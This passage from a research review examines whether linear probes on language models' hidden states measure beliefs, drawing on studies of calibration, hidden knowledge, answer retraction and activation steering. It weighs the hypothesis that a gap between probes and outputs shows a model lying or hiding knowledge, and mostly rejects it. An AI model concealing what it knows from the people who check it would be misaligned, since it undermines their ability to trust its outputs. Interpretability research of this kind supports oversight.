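However, shuffling labels only rules out luck. A probe that detects whether a claim is commonly believed would still pass easily, because common belief matches the real labels better than shuffled ones. Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier can rule out more, depending on how good the classifier is. A classifier that counts words is easy to beat. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used a stronger one based on question embeddings, and their probe mostly failed to beat it on trivia.

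Likelihood is hard to rule out as the explanation for a probe's score because a language model's whole task is to predict text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), again using hidden Markov models, shows that a proper test needs data on which a probe can distinguish belief from likelihood. It compares how well probes recover the probabilities of the hidden states with how well they would do if the model tracked only its next-token predictions. For one process, Mess3, a linear formula converts either set of probabilities into the other, so no linear probe could show which one the model represents. A dataset of simple statements can have nearly the same problem. If the true ending is also the likelier one in almost every sentence, as in "The city of Paris is in France", a good score is little evidence of whether the probe detects truth or likelihood.

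The forum post *When role playing do models believe what they say* tests for agreement with a persona by comparing false statements that people of the persona's era believed with false statements on the same topics that they did not believe. A truth probe on Llama and Qwen models marked down the believed statements less. To check whether the truth probe was only detecting what the persona would say, the post reports a second probe, trained to distinguish the two kinds of statement. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, but as with the probes for different datasets, the angle alone is weak evidence. The post's other controls are more persuasive, since neutral facts and shuffled biographical facts did not produce the effect.

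### Context and realistic errors

The rest of the prompt can affect a score even without role-play. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten et al., 2024) tested three probing methods on four models by placing statements after different contexts. A supporting context should raise a statement's score, a contradicting one should lower it, and an irrelevant one should leave it unchanged. The models took relevant context into account, but irrelevant contexts also had a sizeable effect on where statements fell along the probes' directions.

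A probe score that changes with relevant context can still be called a belief, since people also revise their beliefs when they learn something. But the score changes with irrelevant context too, which is a reason not to treat a single score, at least, as the model's settled view of a fact. This complicates comparisons between models, because fine-tuning could make scores more accurate by making a model less sensitive to irrelevant wording, without changing the information it has learned.

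Schouten and colleagues also found some evidence that the model uses the information along a probe's direction when it assesses statements related to a premise. When they moved the representations of premises along that direction, the representations of related statements moved along it too, although the effect was only partial.

Most of these tests use statements that researchers wrote, but a belief score has to work on mistakes that models make themselves, which tend to be more plausible than "Paris is in Japan". *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio et al., 2025) examined probes on more realistic falsehoods of this kind. In one set of results for Llama and OPT, scores across the layers ranged from about 0.41 to 0.65, far below the near-perfect results on simple statements about cities. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier also performed weakly on sentences that OPT had generated.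 The probes may be weak, or the models may not have detected these errors, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

### A test of all four criteria

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four criteria together on decoder-only language models, which write text one token at a time. They trained linear probes on hidden states and on the outputs of single attention heads, the components within a layer that carry information between tokens.

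Accuracy was strong in the large models. On use, steering along the probe directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence, measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes across datasets, was only moderate. On uniformity, training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains. The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads.

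This is the most direct support so far for treating probe scores as beliefs, but the four results aren't equally strong. The uniformity result depends on how the test separates training domains from test domains. Suppose a model represents truth along (1, 0) for cities and along (0, 1) for animals. A probe trained on both can learn the direction (1, 1), which separates true from false in each domain even though the model has no shared truth direction. Testing on a domain left out of the probe's training, as Cho and colleagues did, would reveal that the model lacks a shared direction.

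Moderate coherence is a more serious limitation in a case like Clinton's, where the question is whether the model's assessment of an answer agrees with its assessment of a closely related fact.

### Whether to call it belief

Mendozza and Søgaard argue that their results fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists count an internal state as a belief if it does enough of what beliefs do, which is to respond to evidence, fit with other beliefs and guide behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein are more cautious. They ask whether it would be useful to treat a representation as a belief, and they accept that language models may have no representation that qualifies.

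They do reject one general argument against belief, that a language model only predicts the next token and so can't be tracking truth. Being trained to predict the next token doesn't rule out tracking truth as a way of doing it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track truth in many areas because it helps them reproduce.

Researchers can also attribute beliefs to a model without looking inside it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly, and estimates it from responses to several prompts. The study tested this approach on kidney disease screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments, and found belief a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do. This result supports using the word "belief", but not the claim that a particular probe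 measures belief.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that probing is a correlational method. Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) argues that even the four criteria can't separate belief from acceptance. People accept a claim when they treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not they believe it, as a defence lawyer may do with a client's innocence. Like beliefs, acceptances guide behaviour, occur across subjects and have to be reasonably consistent, but they vary with what is at stake, while beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts. Telling them apart would take experiments that change the stakes and the evidence separately, and Friedman and Duede think current probing methods are too coarse for this.

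Their objection is somewhat persuasive here, because a model that has just written "Hillary Clinton" may be treating the name as given for the rest of the text. But it is more a reason to run better experiments than to reject probes. Researchers could tell the model that a wrong answer would have serious consequences and check whether the score for the same answer changed.

The sceptics are clearly right that high accuracy from a probe doesn't show that the model has determined whether a statement is true, or that any later computation depends on the information the probe reads. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B identified true statements with 94% accuracy, and takes such results to show that the model determines a statement's truth in its early to middle layers. That accuracy shows only that the information is available at layer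 12.

### What different claims require

Many claims about probes require only that information can be decoded from the model's activations. If a probe ranks answers better than the model's stated confidence does, it is useful for catching errors, whatever it has detected. A probe is also useful if its low scores predict that the model will take an answer back. The stronger claim that the model takes the answer back *because* it treats it as wrong requires evidence that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

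Claims that fine-tuning has implanted a belief depend heavily on whether probe scores are coherent across related statements. If fine-tuning on a false fact changes the score for the trained sentence but not for its paraphrases and consequences, the model may have learned only the wording.

Yang and Jia's claim depends on the stronger reading both before and after fine-tuning. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their criteria for a model at a single time, and they hesitate to say how beliefs should relate to one another when the weights change. A direction that passes all four tests before fine-tuning could fail them afterwards, so researchers would have to repeat the tests on the fine-tuned model.

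## Comparing the probe with the confidence a model expresses

Fitting a probe requires labelled answers and access to the model's hidden states. The model's output is easier to get, and it provides three measures of confidence that might make the probe unnecessary.

Token probabilities are available whenever a model writes an answer. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability that the model would generate that exact wording. Longer answers tend to get lower values, and equivalent wordings such as "Chicago" and "the city of Chicago" split the probability between them. P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues used, is the token probability of the model's verdict on an answer. Agreement takes more computation, because researchers must sample several answers to the same question and count how many match. Stated confidence requires only an extra instruction in the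 prompt.

Comparing AUROCs doesn't settle whether a probe adds information to one of these measures. Two scores can be equally good overall but make different mistakes. A better test is whether the probe still ranks correct answers higher among answers that the model was equally likely to generate. To add information beyond agreement, the probe has to detect errors that the model repeats every time, and to add to stated confidence, it has to separate right from wrong among answers that all came with, say, "90%". Researchers can also combine the output measures in one classifier and check whether the probe does better than that classifier.

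### Disagreement is not the same as lying

By 2023, several studies had found probes to be slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers compared the difference to deception. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined that interpretation in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, using yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ), and true and false claims written by crowdworkers (CREAK). In GPT-J, a linear probe on the last layer was 62.5% accurate on BoolQ, compared with 61.8% for the model's output. The difference was larger on SciQ (88.6% against 84.1%) and CREAK (71.0% against 50.4%).

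If the model were lying, the probe should often be confidently right while the output is confidently wrong. This was rare on BoolQ and SciQ. In most disagreements, at least one of the two was uncertain. Suppose a model is asked whether Sting is a police officer, and the output gives "yes" a probability of 90% while the probe gives "no" a probability of 55%. The probe is right and the output is wrong, but a score of 55% is hardly evidence that the model has the correct answer and is hiding it. Liu and colleagues call such cases confabulation. They conclude that much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers.

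In other cases, the probe and the output did well on different questions. A weighted average of the two was 90.5% accurate for GPT-J on SciQ, better than either alone, so the output also contained information that the probe missed.

CREAK was the only dataset with a significant number of confident contradictions. But the model's outputs on it were about as accurate as guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably change the pattern. The probe had also been trained on many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on question-answer pairs, its output became more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK. The probe was still 1.7 points more accurate on BoolQ.

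### Ranking the answers to one question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the comparison more precise by ranking many answers to the same question. They pair every correct answer to a question with every wrong one. For a scoring method S, the knowledge score is

K = (pairs in which S gives the correct answer the higher score) / (all pairs).

The full definition averages K over different phrasings of the question, although the experiments use only one phrasing. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if K is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. K resembles AUROC but compares only answers to the same question, so a score can't raise its K by tracking how difficult questions are. A score that tracked only difficulty would give every answer to a question the same value, and its K would be 0 because ties don't count.

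Gekhman and colleagues illustrate this by asking Gemma-2-9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
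| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight, although it gives "Volvo", one of the correct answers, a score of only 0.080.

Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. They chose these four relations because each has a single clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the reference answer if it was not among them, and had another language model grade the candidates. They then compared the probe's score, which is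 internal, with three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

The probe had a higher average K than every external score for all three models and all four relations. Its average lead over the best external score was 57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama and 40% across the three models. These are relative differences, so a 14% gap could mean a K of 0.57 instead of 0.50. P(True) was always the best external score, and it accounted for Llama's small gap. Llama's outputs contained much more information about an answer when Llama judged the answer than when it had to produce it.

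Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge, which they define as an internal score outperforming every possible external score. They could test only a few external scores. They also tried asking the model to state a probability or rating, but this performed poorly. A better prompt for P(True) might narrow the gap, so 57% is an estimate relative to the particular external scores used.

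On average, in 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though none of the model's 1,000 samples was correct and the model assigned that answer a probability below 1%. Luck could account for some of these cases, since a random score would put the correct answer first a fifth of the time with four wrong candidates, though much less often with many.

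The higher K brought a modest practical benefit. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2%, for the models' usual answers, to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised accuracy to 32.0%. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from choosing among its own samples, one percentage point.

### Whether the probe reveals knowledge or adds it

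A trained probe contains information from its labels as well as from the model. If its training data included the spouses of the people in the test questions, a high K might only mean that the probe had memorised them. Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed test questions from the training data. For questions about spouses, they also checked that nobody who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. The hidden state is then the probe's only direct source for a test answer, such as the manufacturer of the Volvo B58. Training on 1,000 questions worked almost as well as training on 2,000.

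Gekhman and colleagues chose examples using knowledge-aware probing, a method meant to stop the probe from predicting labels from a question's difficulty. They used only questions that the model answered correctly. They took that answer as the correct example, then sampled more answers at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, until they got a wrong one. Both examples therefore came from the same question, which the model could probably answer.

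The correct example was always the model's preferred answer and the wrong one came from unusually random sampling, which makes it harder to rule out that the probe learned only how likely the model was to generate each answer. But such a probe should not have outperformed the probability of generating the answer, or given its highest score to answers the model almost never generates.

The labels may still have taught the probe general rules, such as preferring a manufacturer whose name resembles the product's. A text-only classifier trained on the same pairs would show how much such rules contribute. Gekhman and colleagues also didn't compare their way of selecting examples with the alternatives. They considered that comparison unnecessary for showing that hidden knowledge exists.

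The most reasonable conclusion is that the hidden states contain information about particular facts and that the probe learns from the labels how to read it. "Knowledge" is still a strong word for this, because K doesn't test related facts. A model could rank "Paris" first as the capital of France without being able to place Paris in France. In the Clinton case, K would not show whether the model's assessment of the answer is consistent with its answers about her birthplace.

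### What stated confidence reflects

Most users see a model's stated confidence, which is only weakly related to its token probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On eight tasks with fixed answer options, they compared the rating with the probability of the chosen option. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged 0.135, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.48 between averages for each combination of task, model and prompt, but this figure overstates how useful the rating is for a single answer.

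This is partly because many models give nearly every answer a high rating. Zhang and colleagues compare stated confidence to a lossy channel, in which many internal states produce the same number. More varied ratings correlated better with the probabilities, but also tended to be further from them in size. Criticism, praise and even irrelevant text in the prompt raised the ratings without bringing them closer to the probabilities. "Internal confidence" in this study means token probabilities or, on the two open-ended tasks, the variation in meaning among sampled answers. The study doesn't use a probe, so it shows that two kinds of output disagree, but not which is closer to an internal belief.

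Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted two linear probes to a model's hidden states. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation on held-out questions and the second up to 85%. Their weight vectors were almost perpendicular at every layer, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has well-calibrated information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

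The angle only weakly supports that conclusion. Perpendicular directions can have closely related scores, as in the earlier invented example with h = (t + f, f), where both coordinates contain the topic f and so rise and fall together. The two probes also came from different prompts, one asking only for an answer and the other only for a confidence rating. Poulis and colleagues found that changing the prompt alone can turn a truth direction by almost 90 degrees.

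Miao and Ungar avoided the second problem in another comparison by computing both directions from the same prompt, using differences in means. When the prompt asked the model only to rate its confidence, the cosine similarity reached +0.26, so the directions were partly aligned. When the prompt asked it to answer and rate its confidence together, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. This is better evidence of a mismatch, but only for the joint prompt.

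Steering Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states along the confidence direction changed the confidence it stated. On mathematics problems, its average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with strong downward steering and 86% with strong upward steering. This doesn't show that stated confidence normally depends on the accuracy direction. The accuracy probe also used only the question, so it predicted whether the model would succeed rather than whether a particular answer was correct.

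### Better calibration with the same ranking

Forecasting models show why ranking and calibration need separate comparisons. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers had trained to answer questions about news events from retrieved articles. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer and stated a probability that the answer was right. The probe used a summary of how the hidden states varied together across the text, rather than a single hidden state, so it was not a linear probe in the usual sense.

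The probe and the stated probability ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But the stated probabilities were too high. Answers with a stated probability of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with about 75% were right 44% of the time. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence, was 0.093 for the stated probability and 0.044 for the probe.

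Liu and colleagues found the same kind of advantage in 2023. It doesn't require any hidden information about which forecasts are wrong, because a developer with labelled forecasts could learn to read "93%" as 70%. Sarfati and colleagues rescaled the output in this way in a separate test on competition mathematics. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state its confidence, the rescaled statements had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best output measure. For the original Qwen3-8B, the probe was better at both calibration and ranking.

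The forecasting results for two general-purpose models were also more favourable to the probe. In GLM-4.5-Air, the probe's AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. The advantage remained after Sarfati and colleagues removed cases where the model had already written its answer or probability in its reasoning. In GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar advantage was no longer statistically clear after such a check, although the probe was much better calibrated.

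Sarfati and colleagues also removed articles from the prompt or added false ones, and compared the change in the stated forecast with the change in the probe's score. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. In 107 cases, removing an article noticeably changed the forecast but not the written reasoning, and the probe's score moved with the forecast in 79% of these. The written reasoning may simply leave out an influence on the forecast, so Sarfati and colleagues' description of the probe as a lie detector is too strong. The result also shows that the probe follows the model's stated probability, not that it finds a belief the statement conceals.

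### Errors the model repeats every time

Agreement among samples doesn't reveal an error when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested probes on these errors in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The models had to calculate figures such as growth rates from company filings. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it. On FinQA, a set of about 6,100 questions, between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

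The probe used the hidden state averaged over the whole answer, at two-thirds of the model's depth. Among confident answers, its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.77, while the best single output measure for each model reached 0.55 to 0.63. Wang also trained a classifier on four output measures, including P(True), and the probe still scored 0.11 to 0.16 higher. Both were trained on the same labelled examples, so this result is stronger evidence that the hidden state contains additional information than a comparison with an untrained output measure.

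Some of the probe's success came from surface features of the text. In a smaller test, a probe on a randomly initialised copy of Qwen3-8B, which had learned nothing about language or finance, had an AUROC of about 0.63. Wang therefore uses 0.63 as the baseline instead of 0.5, the AUROC expected by chance. The probe's 0.68 is about 0.05 above that baseline, compared with 0.18 above chance.

A probe that read only the prompt, before the model had written anything, recovered most of the advantage, and reading the answer added at most 0.04 to the AUROC. The probe may therefore have learned mainly which questions lead to repeated errors, so its advantage is weak evidence that the model treats its own answer as wrong. The probe is still useful for deciding which answers a person should check. Reviewing the 20% of Qwen's FinQA answers that the probe ranked most likely to be wrong caught 45% of the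 errors, compared with 38% for the combined output measures. However, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang trained it on one financial dataset and tested it on the other.

### Detecting an error without predicting failure

Even when a probe detects an error reliably, the model may not act on that information. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. A linear probe distinguished these from unaltered problems with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five Qwen and Llama variants tested. It also detected types of error it had not been trained on, with AUROCs above 0.91.

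The same probe could not predict which inserted errors would make the final answer wrong. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. The models' stated confidence didn't predict this either. When asked to rate their confidence, the models used almost only the two ends of the scale, and answers at both ends were wrong about equally often.

Goel and colleagues trained their probe to detect an error in the context, so a probe trained on final outcomes might predict failure better. They also had few failures to test their probe on, because an inserted error counted as causing a failure only if the model could solve the unaltered problem. The four variants without extended reasoning solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered problems.

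When Goel and colleagues tried to correct the errors by having the model redo the altered step, the probe raised an alarm on between 32% and 39% of problems, down from nearly all, but the final answers did not become correspondingly more accurate. So the signal the probe detected was probably not the main cause of the wrong answers. Similarly, a low belief score for "Hillary Clinton" could be accurate without leading the model to take the answer back.

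## Testing the probe against self-correction

Yang and Jia tested whether models retract the answers that a probe scores as wrong. They define retracting as immediately acknowledging, without being asked by the user, that an answer is wrong or doesn't fully meet the request. The model doesn't have to go on to find the right answer.

### Errors the model could recognise

Yang and Jia used two kinds of question that models often get wrong. WIKIDATA questions ask for someone with a particular profession and birthplace, as in "Name a writer who was born in Oran, Algeria." CELEBRITY questions name a celebrity's little-known parent and ask for the child. These are hard for models even when they can name the celebrity's parent.

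Yang and Jia sampled answers from Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B, then asked each model direct questions about its answers, such as where Hillary Clinton was born and what her profession is. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies showed that it didn't fit the original question, and a correct one only if the model got all the direct questions right. Each model therefore had the stored knowledge to reject every wrong answer in its test.

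They then placed the answer at the start of the model's reply, without a full stop, and let the model continue. A larger Llama model judged whether the continuation retracted the answer. Its judgments matched human judgments in 77 of 80 cases.

The models rarely retracted their answers. On WIKIDATA, Llama retracted 25.8% of its wrong answers, Olmo 13.2% and Qwen 11.2%. On CELEBRITY, Llama retracted 14.8%, Olmo 1.5% and Qwen 2.9%. Between 77% and 99% of the retracted answers were wrong. Llama's WIKIDATA results work out to 155 retractions among 601 wrong answers and 17 among 601 correct ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama3.1 did better, retracting 53% of its wrong WIKIDATA answers.

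The 8-billion-parameter Llama retracted 46% of its wrong answers when the question began "Can you name", but only 6% when it ended "Just name one". The model's stored knowledge was the same in both cases, so a failure to retract may partly result from a prompt that calls for a short reply.

### What the belief scores predicted

Yang and Jia trained their probes on 2,400 answers to trivia and science questions from three public datasets. Half were wrong answers written by GPT-4-turbo. None of the data concerned retraction. They fitted one probe per layer to the hidden state after the answer, and applied the probes unchanged to WIKIDATA and CELEBRITY. They then measured how well a high score separated correct answers from wrong ones, and how well a low score separated answers the model retracted from those it did not.

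Starting in the middle layers, the scores predicted retraction much better than they predicted correctness. Qwen and Olmo showed the same pattern on WIKIDATA but retracted too few CELEBRITY answers for a meaningful test. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, Yang and Jia trained the probes on 8,000 examples from more varied sources. These probes predicted retraction moderately well at layers 29 to 35 of 80, again better than they predicted correctness.

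Measures of uncertainty did not predict retraction. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on WIKIDATA, Yang and Jia found an AUROC of 0.518 for token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The AUROC was 0.533 for the share of five sampled answers that disagreed with the given one, and 0.505 for the entropy of those five answers.

A model may let a wrong answer stand, despite having the knowledge to reject it, because it treats the answer as correct at that moment or because it treats it as wrong without saying so. If it treats the answer as wrong, the belief scores should be low for wrong answers even when the model doesn't retract them, and so should separate correct answers from wrong ones fairly well. The scores did not separate them well, and Yang and Jia conclude that the model has a false momentary belief. On this view, Llama can say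 that Clinton was born in Chicago when asked, but doesn't apply that fact when it has just named her as a New Yorker.

Another interpretation is that the probe tracks how likely the model is to retract an answer, for whatever reason. Such a probe would also predict retraction well and correctness badly. We can't use the poor result on correctness to choose between these interpretations, because it is evidence of false beliefs only if the probe measures belief.

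The labels in the training data recorded correctness, which gives some support to Yang and Jia's reading. But a model that reads a wrong trivia answer may both treat it as wrong and become ready to object to it. The two properties would then occur together in the training data, and a probe could learn either.

The probe might also have learned how expected an answer is. GPT-4-turbo's wrong answers are often ones that the tested model would not have given. In WIKIDATA, however, all the wrong answers came from the tested model, while many of the correct ones did not. Because the models were rarely right, Yang and Jia added reference answers for which the model had answered the direct questions correctly. A score that measured how expected an answer was could therefore rate the model's own errors above unfamiliar correct names, which would lower the AUROC for correctness even if the model had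 no false beliefs. The entropy result doesn't rule this out, because entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are, not the probability of the particular name. A cleaner test would compare only right and wrong answers that the model had generated itself.

### Steering the answer

A correlation between scores and retraction doesn't show that one affects the other, so Yang and Jia also changed the hidden states. At each layer, they took the difference in means between correct and wrong trivia answers, v, and altered the hidden state h at the last token of a new answer:

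h′ = h + αv or h′ = h − αv.

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Adding the vector (positive steering) moves the state towards the states of correct answers, and subtracting it (negative steering) moves it towards those of wrong answers. Yang and Jia did not apply the vector at later tokens.

They chose the layers and the strength by hand on ten extra wrong WIKIDATA answers, looking for the smallest change that worked and still produced natural text. For Llama, they chose layers 6 to 14 with α = 1.2. When they steered layers 0 to 30 instead, Llama followed every name with "nor".

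| WIKIDATA | Wrong answers retracted, no steering | Negative steering | Positive steering | Precision with negative steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.8% | 92.7% | 0.7% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2% | 83.6% | 1.3% | 0.51 |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2% | 76.2% | 0.2% | 0.52 |

Precision is the share of retracted answers that were wrong. On both datasets, negative steering made all three models retract over 70% of their answers, counting both correct and wrong ones, while positive steering almost eliminated retraction. For Llama on WIKIDATA, the pattern held when Yang and Jia reworded the question or sampled the continuation instead of always taking the most likely token.

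Negative steering doesn't help a model find its errors. With negative steering, Llama retracted 557 of the 601 wrong WIKIDATA answers, but also 523 of the 601 correct ones. That is a precision of 0.52, compared with 0.50 for retracting answers at random. Qwen's precision on CELEBRITY was 0.85, but random retraction would give about 0.88, because about 88% of the answers in that test set were wrong.

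This is the expected result if steering changed the model's assessment of its answers, because a model that treats every answer as wrong should retract the correct ones too. But a vector that made the model more likely to retract answers without changing its assessment of them would have the same effect. Generic disruption is a less likely explanation, since adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects.

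Yang and Jia also built a vector directly from retraction, by comparing WIKIDATA answers that Llama had retracted with answers it had not. This vector made Llama retract 73.2% of wrong WIKIDATA answers and 66.3% of wrong CELEBRITY answers, compared with 92.7% and 76.8% for their trivia vector. If the trivia vector were only an indirect way of finding readiness to retract, the retraction vector should have worked at least as well.

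That is some evidence against the alternative interpretation, but the retraction vector was a weak comparison. It was built from the few answers Llama had retracted, and it picked up a quirk of those examples. About 57% of the WIKIDATA retractions it produced turned the name into a possessive, as in "Hillary Clinton's friend", which technically withdraws the answer, but in an odd way.

The trivia vector also affected Llama's mathematics. Yang and Jia collected 188 GSM8K problems that Llama had got wrong, and GPT-4.1 marked the first wrong token in each solution. Negative steering at that token and the nine before it led to a correct final answer in 37.8% of cases. Positive steering, which should have made the model stand by its mistake, did so in 17.6%. Since steering in either direction fixed some errors, only the difference of about 20 percentage points is evidence that the direction mattered.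 Llama also didn't have to find the mistake, because GPT-4.1 had located it.

### Why steering produces retractions

Steering affects retraction partly by changing whether the model keeps writing, since a model that stops right after its answer can't retract it. Yang and Jia measured the stop rate, which is how often a full stop or an end-of-text token comes directly after the answer. For Llama on WIKIDATA, it was 74% without steering, 0.2% with negative steering and 99% with positive steering. With negative steering, the models tended to add the named person's birthplace or profession, which could expose the conflict with the question.

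To isolate this effect, Yang and Jia added "is" after the name so that the model had to continue. The added word alone raised Llama's retraction rate for wrong WIKIDATA answers from 25.8% to 57.4%. With "is" added, negative steering raised the rate to 97.2%, and positive steering lowered it to 32.1%, still above the original 25.8%. On CELEBRITY, the word alone made almost no difference.

Llama's failures to retract on WIKIDATA can't all come from a settled belief that the answer is correct, because in many cases the model retracted the answer once it had to say more about the person.

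Stopping explains much less in Qwen. Without steering, Qwen stopped directly after only 0.3% of its WIKIDATA answers, yet it retracted just 11.2% of the wrong ones. Negative steering raised its stop rate to 2.7% and its retraction rate to 83.6%. Steering must have changed what Qwen wrote after the answer, as well as whether it kept writing.

A change at the last token of the answer can affect later text through attention, which lets each token use information from earlier ones. For each token i up to and including the current one, the model computes an attention weight aᵢ, which sets how much the token contributes, and a value vector uᵢ, which is the content it contributes. The current token receives the sum of aᵢuᵢ over these tokens.

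Steering could affect the attention weights or the value vectors. Negative steering increased the attention from the last token of the answer to the answer by about 0.03 on average. To see whether the weights or the value vectors mattered more, Yang and Jia saved one or the other for that token from a steered run and copied them into an unsteered run, a technique called activation patching. The table gives the share of wrong answers that Llama retracted, with "is" added in every case.

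| Change made to the run | WIKIDATA | CELEBRITY |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 14.3% |
| Weights copied from negative steering | 59.4% | 15.7% |
| Values copied from negative steering | 97.8% | 55.7% |
| Full negative steering | 97.2% | 82.3% |
| Weights copied from positive steering | 56.9% | 13.8% |
| Values copied from positive steering | 33.1% | 8.5% |
| Full positive steering | 32.1% | 7.3% |

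For negative steering, the value vectors reproduced the whole effect on WIKIDATA and about three-fifths of it on CELEBRITY. The attention weights reproduced almost none. So negative steering worked mainly by changing the information later tokens received from the answer, and only slightly by changing how much they attended to it.

The comparison somewhat favours the value vectors, because Yang and Jia copied them at every layer but copied attention weights from only 48 heads. The value vectors also accounted for less of the effect when "is" was absent. In that case, copying them from the negatively steered run raised retraction of wrong WIKIDATA answers to 54.4%, compared with 92.7% for full steering, presumably because much of the full effect came from preventing Llama from ending its response.

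Patching shows the route by which steering affects retraction, but a belief and a readiness to retract could both act through that route. To tell them apart, researchers need to test whether the same signal also affects other behaviour that a belief should influence.

### One signal, several uses

Stated confidence is one such behaviour. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for where Gemma 3 27B forms the confidence it later states. They found a signal at the newline right after the answer. Steering there raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25, while steering at the next token had no effect.

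They also copied the newline's hidden state from one question to another. Copying the state from a low-confidence answer to a high-confidence one lowered the confidence Gemma stated, and copying in the other direction raised it. Copying between answers of similar confidence had a smaller effect, so the change wasn't simply disruption from inserting another question's state. Copying is also a more natural intervention than steering, because the model itself produced the copied state.

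Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, then tested whether the state at this newline also contributes to error detection. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions. In a new prompt, it was given each question with its own answer and asked whether the answer was correct. It then answered the question again. It approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

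A linear probe on the newline's hidden state predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. Among wrong answers alone, it reached 0.958, compared with 0.715 for a classifier that combined the answer's token probabilities with the stated confidence. The newline comes before the instruction to verify the answer, so its hidden state contained most of the information needed to predict the verdict before the model was asked for one. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B, where the probe reached 0.917 among wrong answers and the classifier reached 0.646.

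These figures aren't comparable with Yang and Jia's. Kumaran and colleagues trained their probe directly on the model's verdicts about its own answers. Yang and Jia trained theirs on the correctness of unrelated trivia answers, so it is more surprising that their probes predicted retraction.

To check for surface cues, Kumaran and colleagues trained a classifier on 202 features: 100 word-based features of the question, 100 of the answer, and the length of each. It predicted the verdict with an AUROC of only 0.564 and added nothing to the behavioural measures. A probe on the third token of the question, which comes before the answer, also did not improve on those measures. Common words or answer length are therefore unlikely to explain the result. Question embeddings like those Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used would have been a harder test.

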